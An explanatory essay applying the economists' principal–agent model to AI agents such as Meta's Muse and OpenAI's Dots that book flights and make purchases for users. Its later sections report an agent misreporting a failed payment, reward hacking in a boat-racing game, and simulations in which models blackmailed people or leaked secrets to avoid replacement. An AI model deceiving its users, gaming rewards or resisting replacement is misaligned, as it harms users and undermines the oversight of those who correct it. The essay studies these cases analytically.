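# The Principal–Agent Model Applied to AI Systems That Transact with Third Parties on People's Behalf

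## Principals, agents and third parties

The principal–agent model is economists' standard tool for studying delegation. A principal wants something done, an agent does it, and economists use the model to work out what goes wrong when the two want or know different things. On its face, the model also fits the newer case of AI systems that buy, book and negotiate with outsiders on behalf of a person or firm.

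Suppose a user tells an AI agent (software that can plan and carry out a task with little direction) to book a seat on a flight from London to Lisbon next Friday for under £150. The user is the principal, the AI agent is the agent, and the airline is the third party, the outsider with whom the agent deals. The simplest version of the model leaves out the provider, which is the company that trains, hosts or sells the AI agent.

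AI agents can already book flights for people. According to Airways Magazine's *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval*, the airline announced on 24 November 2026 that customers in the UK could use Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, to search flights, compare live prices and complete a booking after granting permission. The month before, easyJet's link with ChatGPT could only search for flights, and customers had to buy on the airline's own website. Third parties can also refuse to deal with an agent. United Airlines said on 11 November that it was restricting unauthorised outside agents, citing the security of customers' accounts.

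Two consumer products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had brought AI agents to a wide public by the end of 2026. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Shopping is their most common use of it, with an average purchase of over $200, as Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports from Meta's October earnings call. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, describes Dots as assistants inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user opens to them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one. American subscribers on either plan can approve a Dot's purchases through a digital wallet, according to Keverenge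 (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. In August the financial company Mercury also began to issue payment cards to its business customers' AI agents, which PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026) likens to giving a new employee a corporate card.

### Why people delegate

Besides paying the price, a buyer has to find out what is on offer, compare the options, haggle or fill in forms, and check that the goods arrive. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs, and since Ronald Coase's work of 1937 they have used them to explain why firms and middlemen exist. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that the main economic promise of AI agents is to make these costs much smaller. On their account, people will want an AI agent for the same reasons they want a human one: its time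 is cheaper than theirs, it is better at the task, or they don't want the other side to know who is buying.

The agent need not be better than the user for this to make sense. A traveller may accept a slightly worse flight to avoid spending an evening on comparison sites. Shahidi and colleagues also expect AI agents to take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and they think this may matter more than the hours saved on existing chores. Few people keep checking the price of a television after buying it, for example, but in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that one the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

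All this was a forecast, written before Muse and Dots existed. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question, partly because cheap agents could congest markets and make prices harder to understand. The basic claim about search costs seems sound, but how much of the saving users keep depends on how often the agent makes mistakes.

Rasmusen (2004), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, supplies the pieces of that calculation. Let $c_{na}$ be the cost of making the purchase with no agent and $c_a$ the lower cost of making it through one. With probability $f$ the agent orders the wrong thing, which is worth $X$ less to the principal than the right thing. The principal and the third party can each spend something, $c_p$ and $c_t$, on care to prevent such errors. Taking the two of them together, delegation pays when

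$$c_{na} - c_a > fX + c_p + c_t$$

Suppose the user would need an hour, which they value at £40, to search for the Lisbon flight. The AI agent costs nothing extra to run, the user spends £5 worth of attention checking its choice, and the airline takes no special care. A wrong booking wastes a non-refundable £150. If the agent errs once in 25 bookings, the expected loss is £6 and delegation leaves the user £29 better off. If it errs once in four, the expected loss is £37.50 and delegation leaves the user £2.50 worse off.

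### What delegation costs

Some errors involve no bad faith. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between a principal who cannot fully say what he or she wants and an agent that misreads what the principal did say. A traveller might forget to mention a suitcase, or might mention it to an agent that wrongly assumes a cabin bag is enough. The risk grows with the number of things the principal cares about, so Shahidi and colleagues think it is easier to delegate selling a house, where price and speed are the main concerns, than buying one. Booking a flight lies somewhere between the two.

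Economists have concentrated instead on losses that arise because the agent has aims of its own. They usually assume that the agent fully understands the task, and they classify the resulting problems by what the principal cannot observe.

*Hidden action*, or moral hazard, means that the principal cannot observe what the agent does or how carefully it does it. For example, when an AI agent reports that the best fare is £142, the user cannot tell from the message whether it searched thirty sites or three.

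*Hidden information*, or adverse selection, means that the principal does not know how good the agent is or does not have facts that the agent has. A user choosing between two AI agents cannot tell which reads fare conditions more accurately. The chosen agent may then find a cheaper flight from another London airport and leave it out of its report.

One early incident illustrates how far an agent's account can differ from what happened. According to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a journalist's test for The Information, Muse reported that a hotel payment had failed and the card had not been charged, when the charge had gone through. When shown a screenshot of the charge, it produced a confirmation number. It had also booked the room twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking. This is a single, second-hand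 case, and nothing in it suggests that Muse had aims of its own, but the journalist's only independent check on the agent's account was the card record.

The general theory of such problems took shape in the early 1970s. In *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973), Stephen Ross described agency as a relation that exists wherever one party acts for another in some range of decisions. He examined how a principal should set the agent's fee when the agent will choose whatever act suits it best under that fee. Such a fee is an incentive contract, a rule that ties the agent's reward to an observable result. Incentive contracts were already old (landlords took a share of the crop, employers paid by the piece), and economists had analysed some of them, but Ross stated the choice of fee as a general problem. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied the idea to the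 company and asked what the conflict between principal and agent costs and who pays for it.

Their central case is a manager who owns the whole of a firm and then sells part of it. As sole owner, the manager who orders a £1,000 carpet for the office pays £1,000. After selling 40 per cent of the shares to outsiders, the same manager bears only £600 of the price and so buys more carpet. Jensen and Meckling called the total loss from such conflicts the agency cost, and divided it into three parts:

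- *Monitoring* is what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent. In the flight example it is the £5 worth of attention that the user gives to the proposed booking.
- *Bonding* is what the agent spends on guaranteeing that it will not harm the principal, or that it will pay compensation if it does. A human travel agent might post a deposit. With an AI agent the expense falls on the provider, which might, say, promise refunds for mistaken bookings and add £1 a booking to its charges to cover them.
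- *Residual loss* is what remains after sensible spending on the other two. If the agent books at £142 and a perfectly faithful one would have found the same journey for £130, the residual loss is £12.

The agency cost of this booking is therefore £18. This cost is measured against a perfectly faithful agent, which nobody can hire, so a positive agency cost does not mean that delegation was a mistake. The user may still be much better off than if they had spent an evening searching. Spending another pound on checking is worthwhile only if it reduces the residual loss by more than a pound, so the user should not aim to eliminate that loss entirely.

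Jensen and Meckling also argued that the party that causes the cost tends to bear it. Outside investors foresee spending on perks like the carpets and offer less for the shares, so the owner who sells them bears the loss in advance and has a reason to pay for auditors and other assurances that raise the price. The same logic would help users of AI agents if they could foresee how far an agent will stray from their interests. They would pay less for an agent that strays further, and its provider would have a reason to improve it. But hidden information prevents users from making that forecast, and in late 2026 most of them had known these products for only weeks.

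### The economist's question and the lawyer's

The airline has hardly figured in the discussion so far. The definitions of hidden action and agency cost would be the same if the agent had to dig a ditch instead of book a flight.

Economists and lawyers both study principals and agents, but Rasmusen explains that they worry about different things. Economists worry that the agent will do too little, and look for an arrangement that induces the right action. Lawyers want to know who pays after an agent has done the wrong thing, such as placing an order it was told not to place or driving the delivery van into a school bus. Rasmusen notes that in the lawyers' cases, the agent's misconduct often does the principal no direct harm.

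Suppose the AI agent books a flight to Porto instead of Lisbon. An economist would ask what instructions, checks or rewards would have led the agent to book Lisbon, a question that involves only the user and the agent. A lawyer must also consider the airline. If a court would not hold the user to the contract, the user has lost only a little time, while the airline has held a seat it might have sold to someone else. The dispute is then between the user and the airline, who never spoke to each other, and it depends largely on whether the agent had authority, meaning the power to bind the principal.

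Rasmusen does not consider making the agent pay for the loss, because a human agent is usually too poor to cover it or too hard to sue. This assumption fits an AI agent even better, since it has no money of its own. He therefore chooses between the principal and the third party. With an AI agent, the provider could also bear the loss, since it may be rich, is easy to find and designed the agent that made the mistake.

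The two inquiries overlap in one respect. A rule about who pays for wrong tickets also changes how carefully people act beforehand, because whoever expects to pay has a reason to prevent mistakes.

### Two senses of responsibility

When people say that an AI agent acts "on its own responsibility", they may mean that it decides without asking for approval, or that it answers for the consequences of its decisions. Either can be true without the other. An employee with a company card may choose a hotel without asking anyone, but the employer still pays the bill. A parent who guarantees a student's rent answers for the consequences of the student's decisions without making them.

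AI agents already commonly make decisions without approval, though the big consumer products generally leave them unsupervised only up to the point of payment. Meta's Muse keeps comparing products after the user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a card. Similarly, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the agent never sees the card number.

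An approval screen guards well against a purchase the user never wanted, but rather badly against a poor choice among purchases the user might have wanted. A traveller who approves a £142 flight to Lisbon sees one itinerary and none of the forty that the agent discarded. The order itself can also mislead. As GeekRadar points out, the total can look plausible even when the shoe size is wrong.

The line at payment between what an agent does alone and what it leaves to its principal may also move. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to hand over more of the purchase over time. Shahidi and colleagues treat where to draw this line as a central problem in designing an agent, which has to learn when to act alone and when to defer.

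People disagree about who is responsible for the consequences. Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", meaning that a user who lets an agent pay has not obviously accepted every judgement it makes about what to pay for. Mastercard is preparing for agents that overspend, and Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, presents accountability for them as a question business leaders have yet to settle. Better records solve only part of the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by AI agents, records the information each participant received, which is useful evidence in a dispute. But it doesn't help a user whose agent has bought something the user never approved, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent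 spends your money* (2026). For the ticket to Porto, responsibility could fall on the user, the airline, the provider or, under some proposals, the AI agent itself, although the agent currently owns nothing it could pay with.

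## The standard model of hidden action

Economists developed the standard model of hidden action to describe people, such as a traveller who hires a travel agent to book a flight. The agent can take care by reading the fare conditions, checking the baggage allowance and confirming the date, or she can book the first flight that looks plausible. The traveller never sees which she does. He learns only whether the ticket suits the trip he described.

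The difficulty is that the result depends on luck as well as care. A careful agent sometimes gets the ticket wrong, and a careless one often gets it right. If the ticket were right exactly when the agent had been careful, the traveller could infer the agent's conduct from it and pay accordingly.

### The contract for one ticket

In the textbook version by Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, events run in this order:

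1. The traveller offers a contract, which sets the agent's pay for a right ticket and for a wrong one.
2. The agent accepts or refuses. She cannot haggle.
3. If she accepts, she decides whether to take care.
4. Her care and luck together determine whether the ticket is right.
5. The traveller pays what he promised, and a court will make him do so if necessary.

The contract cannot mention care, because neither the traveller nor the court could verify it. The traveller therefore has to work out how the agent would behave under each possible contract, and then offer the one that is best for himself (Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo, *Moral Hazard*, 2016).

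Suppose care costs the agent £30 in time and trouble, and raises the chance of a right ticket from 0.6 to 0.9. A wrong ticket is worth nothing to the traveller. Carelessness and turning down the job both cost the agent nothing. For now, the agent is also risk-neutral, meaning she values a gamble at its average payout. Let $w_R$ be her pay when the ticket is right and $w_W$ her pay when it is wrong.

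If the traveller wants care, his contract must satisfy two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires that careful work leave the agent at least as well off as refusing the job:

$$0.9w_R + 0.1w_W - 30 \ge 0$$

The *incentive constraint* requires that she do at least as well by taking care as by accepting the job and being careless:

$$0.9w_R + 0.1w_W - 30 \ge 0.6w_R + 0.4w_W$$

The incentive constraint simplifies to $0.3(w_R - w_W) \ge 30$, so she must earn at least £100 more for a right ticket than for a wrong one. This is much more than the £30 that care costs her, because care changes the outcome in only three bookings out of ten.

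Suppose also that pay cannot be negative, so the traveller cannot fine the agent for a wrong ticket. The cheapest contract that induces care then pays nothing for a wrong ticket and a bonus of £100 for a right one. A careful agent earns £90 on average, of which £30 covers the cost of care and £60 is a gain that economists call a rent. The traveller cannot get rid of the rent by offering a smaller bonus, because a careless agent would still collect the £100 six times in ten, or £60 on average, and care must leave her at least as well off.

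If he could observe care, he would pay £30 for it. Since he can't, he has to decide whether care is worth paying an average of £90. When the right ticket is worth £400 to him, he gets $0.9 \times (400 - 100) = 270$ on average with the bonus. Without it, he pays the agent nothing, she takes no care, and he gets $0.6 \times 400 = 240$ on average, so he offers the bonus.

When the right ticket is worth only £250, the traveller gets £135 with the bonus and £150 without it, so he offers no bonus and accepts careless work. This is wasteful, because care would add £75 to the average value of the booking and cost only £30. Care is worth its cost for any ticket worth more than £100, but the traveller pays for it only above £300, so tickets worth between £100 and £300 get too little care.

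### If the agent could pay for mistakes

With the £250 ticket, the £100 bonus would leave the agent £60 better off and the traveller £15 worse off. Both would gain if she paid him £20 in return for the bonus, but she doesn't have £20.

Suppose she does, and puts it down as a deposit. She gets it back plus £80 if the ticket is right, and forfeits it if the ticket is wrong. The two outcomes still differ by £100, so she still takes care. Her rent falls to £40, and the traveller now gets £155 on average and prefers this contract to letting her be careless.

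Each further pound she can afford to lose reduces the rent by a pound, until it reaches zero at £60. She then receives £40 for a right ticket and pays £60 for a wrong one, so a careful agent makes £30 on average, exactly the cost of her care. Laffont and Martimort conclude that hidden action costs the principal nothing in this case. He could get the same result by selling her the job. She would pay him £195 in advance and collect the full £250 if the ticket turned out right. Every pound gained or lost would then be hers, so she would take care for her own sake.

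The combination of hidden action and *limited liability* therefore spoils the original contract. Limited liability means that nobody can make the agent lose more than she owns, so the traveller can only use rewards, which are an expensive way to motivate someone who often succeeds by luck.

Di Tillio points out in *Limited Liability and Risk Aversion* that the rent is only a transfer. With the £400 ticket, the traveller's £270 and the agent's £60 add up to £330, the same total as if he could see everything she did. Waste arises when the rent deters the traveller from paying for care at all. With the £250 ticket, they end up with £150 in total instead of £195.

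### Risk and noisy results

Even an agent with plenty of money may not want to stake £60 on a ticket, because one careful booking in ten goes wrong anyway. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they would rather have £30 for certain than a gamble that averages £30. A traveller who wants a risk-averse agent to take the gamble must pay her extra. Unlike the rent, this payment makes nobody better off. It only compensates her for the risk, so Di Tillio counts it as a loss even when the contract goes ahead.

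Economists often study this problem with a linear contract, in which pay rises in a straight line with the result. Suppose a company hires the agent to save money on its flights. Her result on each trip is the saving $x$, in pounds, compared with the standard fare:

$$x = e + \varepsilon$$

Here $e$ is her effort, measured by the saving it produces on average, and $\varepsilon$ is luck, which averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. A larger $\sigma^2$ means that results are noisier. The company pays her $F + bx$, where $F$ is a fixed fee and $b$ is the bonus rate, her share of each pound saved. Effort costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$, so a larger $c$ means that extra effort becomes costly more quickly. Finally, $r$ measures how strongly she dislikes risk. If luck follows the bell-shaped normal distribution and her dislike of risk does not depend on her wealth, the contract is worth as much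 to her as a certain payment of

$$F + be - \tfrac{1}{2}ce^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}rb^2\sigma^2$$

The last term is the price of the risk. She chooses the effort that makes the whole expression largest, which is $e = b/c$. This is the incentive constraint again. The fixed fee has no effect on her effort and only divides the gains between her and the company, so the company sets it just high enough for her to accept. It then pays the company to choose the bonus rate that maximises the two parties' joint gain, $e - \tfrac{1}{2}ce^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}rb^2\sigma^2$. Substituting $e = b/c$ and setting the slope to zero gives

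$$b = \frac{1}{1 + rc\sigma^2}$$

If there is no noise, or the agent doesn't mind risk, the bonus rate is 1 and she keeps every pound she saves. The company takes its share through a negative fixed fee, so this version has no limited liability. Otherwise, noisier results lower the rate. The table uses $r = 0.01$ and $c = 0.02$ and varies the standard deviation $\sigma$, the typical size of the luck in pounds.

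| Typical luck ($\sigma$) | Bonus rate ($b$) | Average saving from effort | Joint gain after the costs of effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 1.00 | £50 | £25 |
| £50 | 0.67 | £33 | £17 |
| £100 | 0.33 | £17 | £8 |

A pound of bonus induces the same effort in every row. In the noisier rows, it also exposes the agent to more risk, which the company has to pay the agent to bear. The company therefore offers a weaker bonus and gets less effort.

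A linear contract is not obviously the best one. James Mirrlees showed that in a single task with this kind of luck, a principal could do almost as well as if he saw the agent's effort by paying a flat wage and imposing a very severe penalty for extremely bad results, which a hard-working agent hardly ever produces. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) regards this solution as wildly unrealistic and traces the problem to the assumption that the agent acts once and never sees how she is doing. A salesperson with a monthly target can see how she is doing, and late in the month she may push sales into the next one because she has already hit the target or has no hope of reaching it. A linear contract, which pays her a fixed share of every sale, gives her no reason to do so.

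Holmström and Milgrom (1987) made this argument precise in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. They found conditions under which a linear contract is the best one to offer an agent who keeps adjusting her effort as results come in, partly because such an agent can exploit anything more complicated.

### Which evidence should affect pay

The company may be able to reduce the noise by looking at more than the result. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) showed that an additional signal makes a better contract possible if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result reveals (the *informativeness principle*).

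In symbols, let $f(x, y; a)$ be the probability of seeing result $x$ and signal $y$ when the agent takes action $a$. The signal is useless if this probability splits into two factors,

$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\,h(x; a)$$

because the action then appears only alongside the result, and anyone who knows $x$ learns nothing more about $a$ from $y$. If the probability does not split in this way, some contract that uses $y$ makes both parties better off, however noisy the signal is.

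Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a component he can't control. If the owner can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. He then bears less risk from bad luck, and motivating him costs the owner less.

The same principle can make care worth paying for on the £250 ticket. Suppose the booking system logs whether the agent opened the page of baggage rules. She opens it in 80 per cent of careful bookings and 20 per cent of careless ones, and at either level of care the visit is unrelated to whether the ticket turns out right. Laffont and Martimort show that when pay cannot be negative, a principal should put the whole reward on the outcome that is the strongest evidence of care. Here that is a right ticket together with a logged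 visit. A careful agent achieves both with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, and a careless one with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$. A bonus of $30/(0.72 - 0.12) = 50$ pounds is enough to induce care. Her expected pay falls from £90 to £36, and her rent from £60 to £6. The traveller now gets £189 on average, compared with £150 if he accepts carelessness.

Evidence about luck can be as useful as evidence about the agent. If fares rose everywhere in the week she booked, a poor saving is weaker evidence that she made little effort, so the company should compare her saving with other agents' savings. Although she has no control over their results, they help the company separate her effort from her luck.

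Other facts that look relevant should not affect the contract. In Holmström's lecture, a householder can make a burglary less likely but cannot affect how much the burglars take. The best insurance policy then has a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest of the loss. Likewise, if care affects only whether the agent makes a mistake, her penalty should not grow with the harm the mistake causes.

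Economists commonly regard the principle as the most robust result in the study of hidden action, according to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. Holmström himself set out its limits. He assumed that the signal costs nothing to collect, and his proof does not show how much the signal is worth, so a weak signal may be worth less than it costs to collect. The principle can also fail if the parties restrict themselves to simple contracts, as they often do.

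A more practical weakness of the baggage log is that an agent whose pay depends on opening the page can open it without reading it.

### Work that nobody measures

So far the agent has decided only how much care or effort to supply. Real jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that this considerably changes the advice about bonuses. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not cover.

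A traveller who books through an agent can easily measure the fare, but it is much harder for him to measure how well the ticket suits him, which depends on the departure time, the connection, the baggage allowance and what happens if his plans change. Suppose the agent will spend an hour on a booking for a flat fee and doesn't mind how she divides it. He can ask for forty minutes on fares and twenty on suitability, and she has no reason to refuse. If he then offers her a share of every pound she takes off the fare, each minute she spends on suitability costs her money. She may well book him a £60 flight that leaves at five in the morning and doesn't include his suitcase.

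The linear contract can show how far the bonus should fall. Let $d$ measure how much effort on one task adds to the cost of further effort on the other. Assume that effort on either task is worth the same to the traveller, and that the agent pays some attention to suitability without a reward. From the two-task model in Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo's survey, the best bonus rate on the fare is then

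$$b = \frac{1 - d/c}{1 + r\sigma^2(c - d^2/c)}$$

When $d = 0$, the tasks do not compete and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Setting $d = 0.01$ in the middle row of the table lowers the bonus rate from 0.67 to 0.36. Even if the traveller measured the fare effort perfectly, the rate would be only 0.5. As $d$ approaches $c$, the tasks compete fully for the agent's attention and the bonus rate falls to zero. If the tasks help each other, $d is negative and the bonus rate should be higher than when $d = 0$. This might happen if comparing fares also taught the agent which tickets include a suitcase.

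Holmström and Milgrom also considered a builder working on someone's home. They proved that if the job is worthless without some quality that nobody can measure, and all tasks draw on the same pool of attention, the best linear contract is a fixed fee with no bonus. This holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result depends on the builder being willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee, which they assume because people take some pleasure in their work up to a point. A builder who worked only when paid for each piece would do nothing for a fixed fee.

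Holmström and Milgrom use the result to explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time while those for home improvements seldom do, although delays upset householders a great deal. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to damage it. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, which is that householders keep changing the design and would make any deadline meaningless.

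Their best evidence comes from Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of electronics firms. The strongest predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople, instead of using independent ones on commission, was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. This fits the theory, since employers can give their own staff weaker incentives and restrict what else they do. But the studies are only indirect evidence of how bonuses affect salespeople's work.

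Holmström's lecture gives an example of the harm strong bonuses can do. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers and measured their performance daily. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties when the practice was discovered. Thousands of employees resigned or lost their jobs.

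Besides finding a better measure, a principal who cares about something he cannot measure can therefore weaken the rewards for competing goals or split the job between agents. One agent might search for low fares on commission while another, paid a flat fee, checks that the ticket suits the trip.

### What the model assumes about the agent

Everything above depends on assumptions that a human travel agent meets reasonably well, and that an AI agent may not:

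1. **She has aims of her own.** Under any contract she does whatever serves them best. If she wanted exactly what the traveller wants, he would have no reason to worry about what he can't see.
2. **Care costs her something.** She may enjoy some of the work, but beyond a certain point she would rather stop.
3. **She wants what the principal can offer.** In the examples this is money, which he can give or withhold according to the result.
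4. **She understands the contract and the odds.** The £100 bonus works because she knows that care raises her chance of earning it from 0.6 to 0.9. It would have no effect on someone who had not grasped this.
5. **She can refuse.** The participation constraint matters only because she has something else to do with her time.
6. **She dislikes risk or cannot pay for large losses.** Otherwise the traveller could sell her the job, provided that he could measure everything he valued about the ticket.
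7. **The principal knows what she is like.** The traveller cannot see what she does, but he knows that care costs her £30, how it changes the odds and how she feels about risk. Economists are still working out what happens without this assumption. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study a seller who hides both costs and effort, and find that the best contract always combines features of the solutions to the two separate problems.

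## Whether an AI system is an agent in the economic sense

A human travel agent has aims of her own, works harder for a bonus, does most of her work out of the traveller's sight and can turn the job down. An AI agent shares some of these features, but others more naturally describe the provider that built it.

### Aims of its own

Early legal scholarship rejected the idea that software could act in its own interest. Margaret Jane Radin wrote in 2000 that computers do not embezzle and that, outside science fiction, none will embark on "a frolic of its own". Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that a bot "is not a utility maximizer". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes both and notes that they wrote decades before the current technology. Bellia thought that bots simply did what their programmers told them, without exercising judgement. If so, an AI agent that books the wrong flight has either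 malfunctioned or obeyed a bad instruction, and the theory of hidden action does not help explain the mistake.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from a similar premise. A human agent has her own wishes, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the system and the designer have the same goal. But the designer has to express that goal as a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behavior, and the score rarely captures everything the designer cares about. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

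The conflict of interest lies in this gap. Let $U(a)$ be the value of action $a$ to the designer, and $R(a)$ the score that the system receives for it. If $a_U$ is the action that maximises $U$, and $a_R$ the one that maximises $R$, the gap costs the designer

$$U(a_U) - U(a_R)$$

Suppose a provider wants what the traveller wants, but scores its booking agent only on how cheap the ticket is. A £142 flight at a convenient hour, with a suitcase included, is worth £250 to the traveller. A £60 flight at five in the morning, without the suitcase, is worth £120. The agent books the £60 flight, which leaves the traveller £60 better off instead of £108. The £48 difference is an agency cost, even though the agent did not act out of self-interest.

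Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems *weakly strategic*, because the system and the human each try to do well by their own standard, even at the other's expense. They expect the two standards to differ routinely, because designers cannot foresee every circumstance and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a reward that a system can learn from.

A system that has learned to score well on a reward may find new ways to do so when circumstances change, and anyone who knows the reward can predict roughly how the system will stray from what its owner wants. That is enough to count as an aim in the standard principal–agent model. A sceptic could answer that the straying is only a design fault, which needs no economics to explain, and that a badly set thermostat also produces results its owner doesn't want. But a thermostat has no aim in this sense, because it follows the same fixed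 rule whatever happens around it.

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the principal–agent model applies wherever an agent has private information and goals that conflict with its principal's. They also argue that language models acquire such goals, including self-preservation, without anyone intending it. They focus mainly on AI systems that delegate to other AI systems, but they extend the argument to human principals.

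They cite simulations by Lynch and colleagues (2025) as evidence. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These scenarios contained a conflict from the start, so they show what a model may do once a conflict exists, but little about how often one arises when a model books a flight. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest.

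Even if an AI agent has aims, its user may not be able to find out what they are. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that developers build AI systems to optimise, as economists assume people do, but that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Some experiments find that language models choose much as textbook economic agents would, while other work questions whether they have stable preferences. Researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

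Rauba and colleagues think the assumption of rational optimisation often suits AI agents better than people, because developers train AI agents on explicit objectives. Their conclusion is hasty, because a principal needs more than this assumption to design a contract. The traveller needed to know the travel agent's costs and odds to set her bonus. Someone who knows only that an AI agent optimises something can expect it to stray, but cannot work out a contract that would stop it.

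### Reward and penalty

Offering an AI agent £100 for the right ticket is pointless if the agent has no use for money. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers tell them to. A developer could perhaps make an agent care about its own funds, but Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that this would create the same conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

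AI systems do respond to another sort of reward during training. As Hadfield and Koh explain in an earlier version of their chapter, a developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a text, then adjusts it towards answers that human raters would score highly or that fit a set of principles the developer has supplied. Finally, hidden instructions sent with each user's request can steer the output further. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest thinking of a contract as a reward structure for a human agent, so it is natural to see training as a contract for an artificial one.

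The comparison between a travel agent's bonus and a training reward is weakest on timing. The travel agent takes care because she expects the bonus. The training reward comes after the act and changes how the system behaves next time. Once training stops, there is in effect no incentive contract. If a user then asks for a flight to Lisbon, the AI system is neither rewarded for booking the right ticket nor penalized for booking the wrong one, unless the provider later uses the episode for more training.

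The provider also writes this contract for millions of users at once, without their input and before they start using the system. The user is rather like a traveller who hires an agent who has spent years working under another firm's bonus scheme. Her habits reflect that firm's targets, and the traveller cannot change those habits by offering a different bonus.

Much of the theory of incentives therefore applies to the provider's problem rather than the user's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmström and Milgrom's advice on jobs with several parts to AI design, and conclude that designers should sometimes leave a measurable goal unrewarded. Other parts of the theory don't apply, since a system in training needs no extra pay for bearing risk and collects no rent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare selling the agent the job to giving the system the true human utility function, which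 designers don't know how to write down.

A user might still try to add an incentive through the request itself. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in *Of Models and Tin Men*, hoped that outside incentives could influence AI agents as bonuses influence salespeople. They first tested whether conflicts arose at all by varying who would see the agent's explanation, and left the study of pay to later research.

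In one experiment, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act in a customer's best interests and also to maximise Shell Oil's profits. The customer had $50,000 and preferred an electric car, and the shop offered a Tesla for $40,000 and a petrol Porsche for $50,000. GPT-4 chose the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 chose it in 62 to 77 per cent of trials, depending on the settings, when Shell would see its explanation, and almost never otherwise.

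These results are weaker evidence of an agent's own aims than they appear. Phelps and Ranson wrote the loyalty to Shell into the prompt as a stand-in for values that training might instil, so the models were choosing between two instructions. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from Shell's approval, so its sensitivity to its audience was not a response to reward. Phelps and Ranson also recorded no choice in 28 of the 120 trials in which GPT-3.5 expected Shell not to see the explanation.

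*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) later varied the reward itself. When the prompt offered money, the self-reported motivation of Mistral 7B, a small open model, was higher before the task, but its performance was about 2 per cent worse. When it stood to lose money instead, it wrote about 4 per cent more, with no significant change in performance. A model trained on human writing can evidently describe itself as more motivated by money without performing better.

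Stronger models can follow a payoff closely when it is part of the task. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, devised a game in which an agent can either answer a question of its own for 0.35 points or pay a cost $k$ to discover a hazard facing its partner. In one version, with scripted partners, discovering the hazard guarantees a team success worth 1 point in all, of which the agent receives a share $\alpha$. Looking for the hazard therefore pays the agent only when

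$$\alpha - k > 0.35$$

If looking takes away 0.10 points, an agent with a 40 per cent share gets a net 0.30 points for looking. It does better to answer its own question, although this leaves the team worse off. With a 50 per cent share, it gets a net 0.40 points, so it does better to look.

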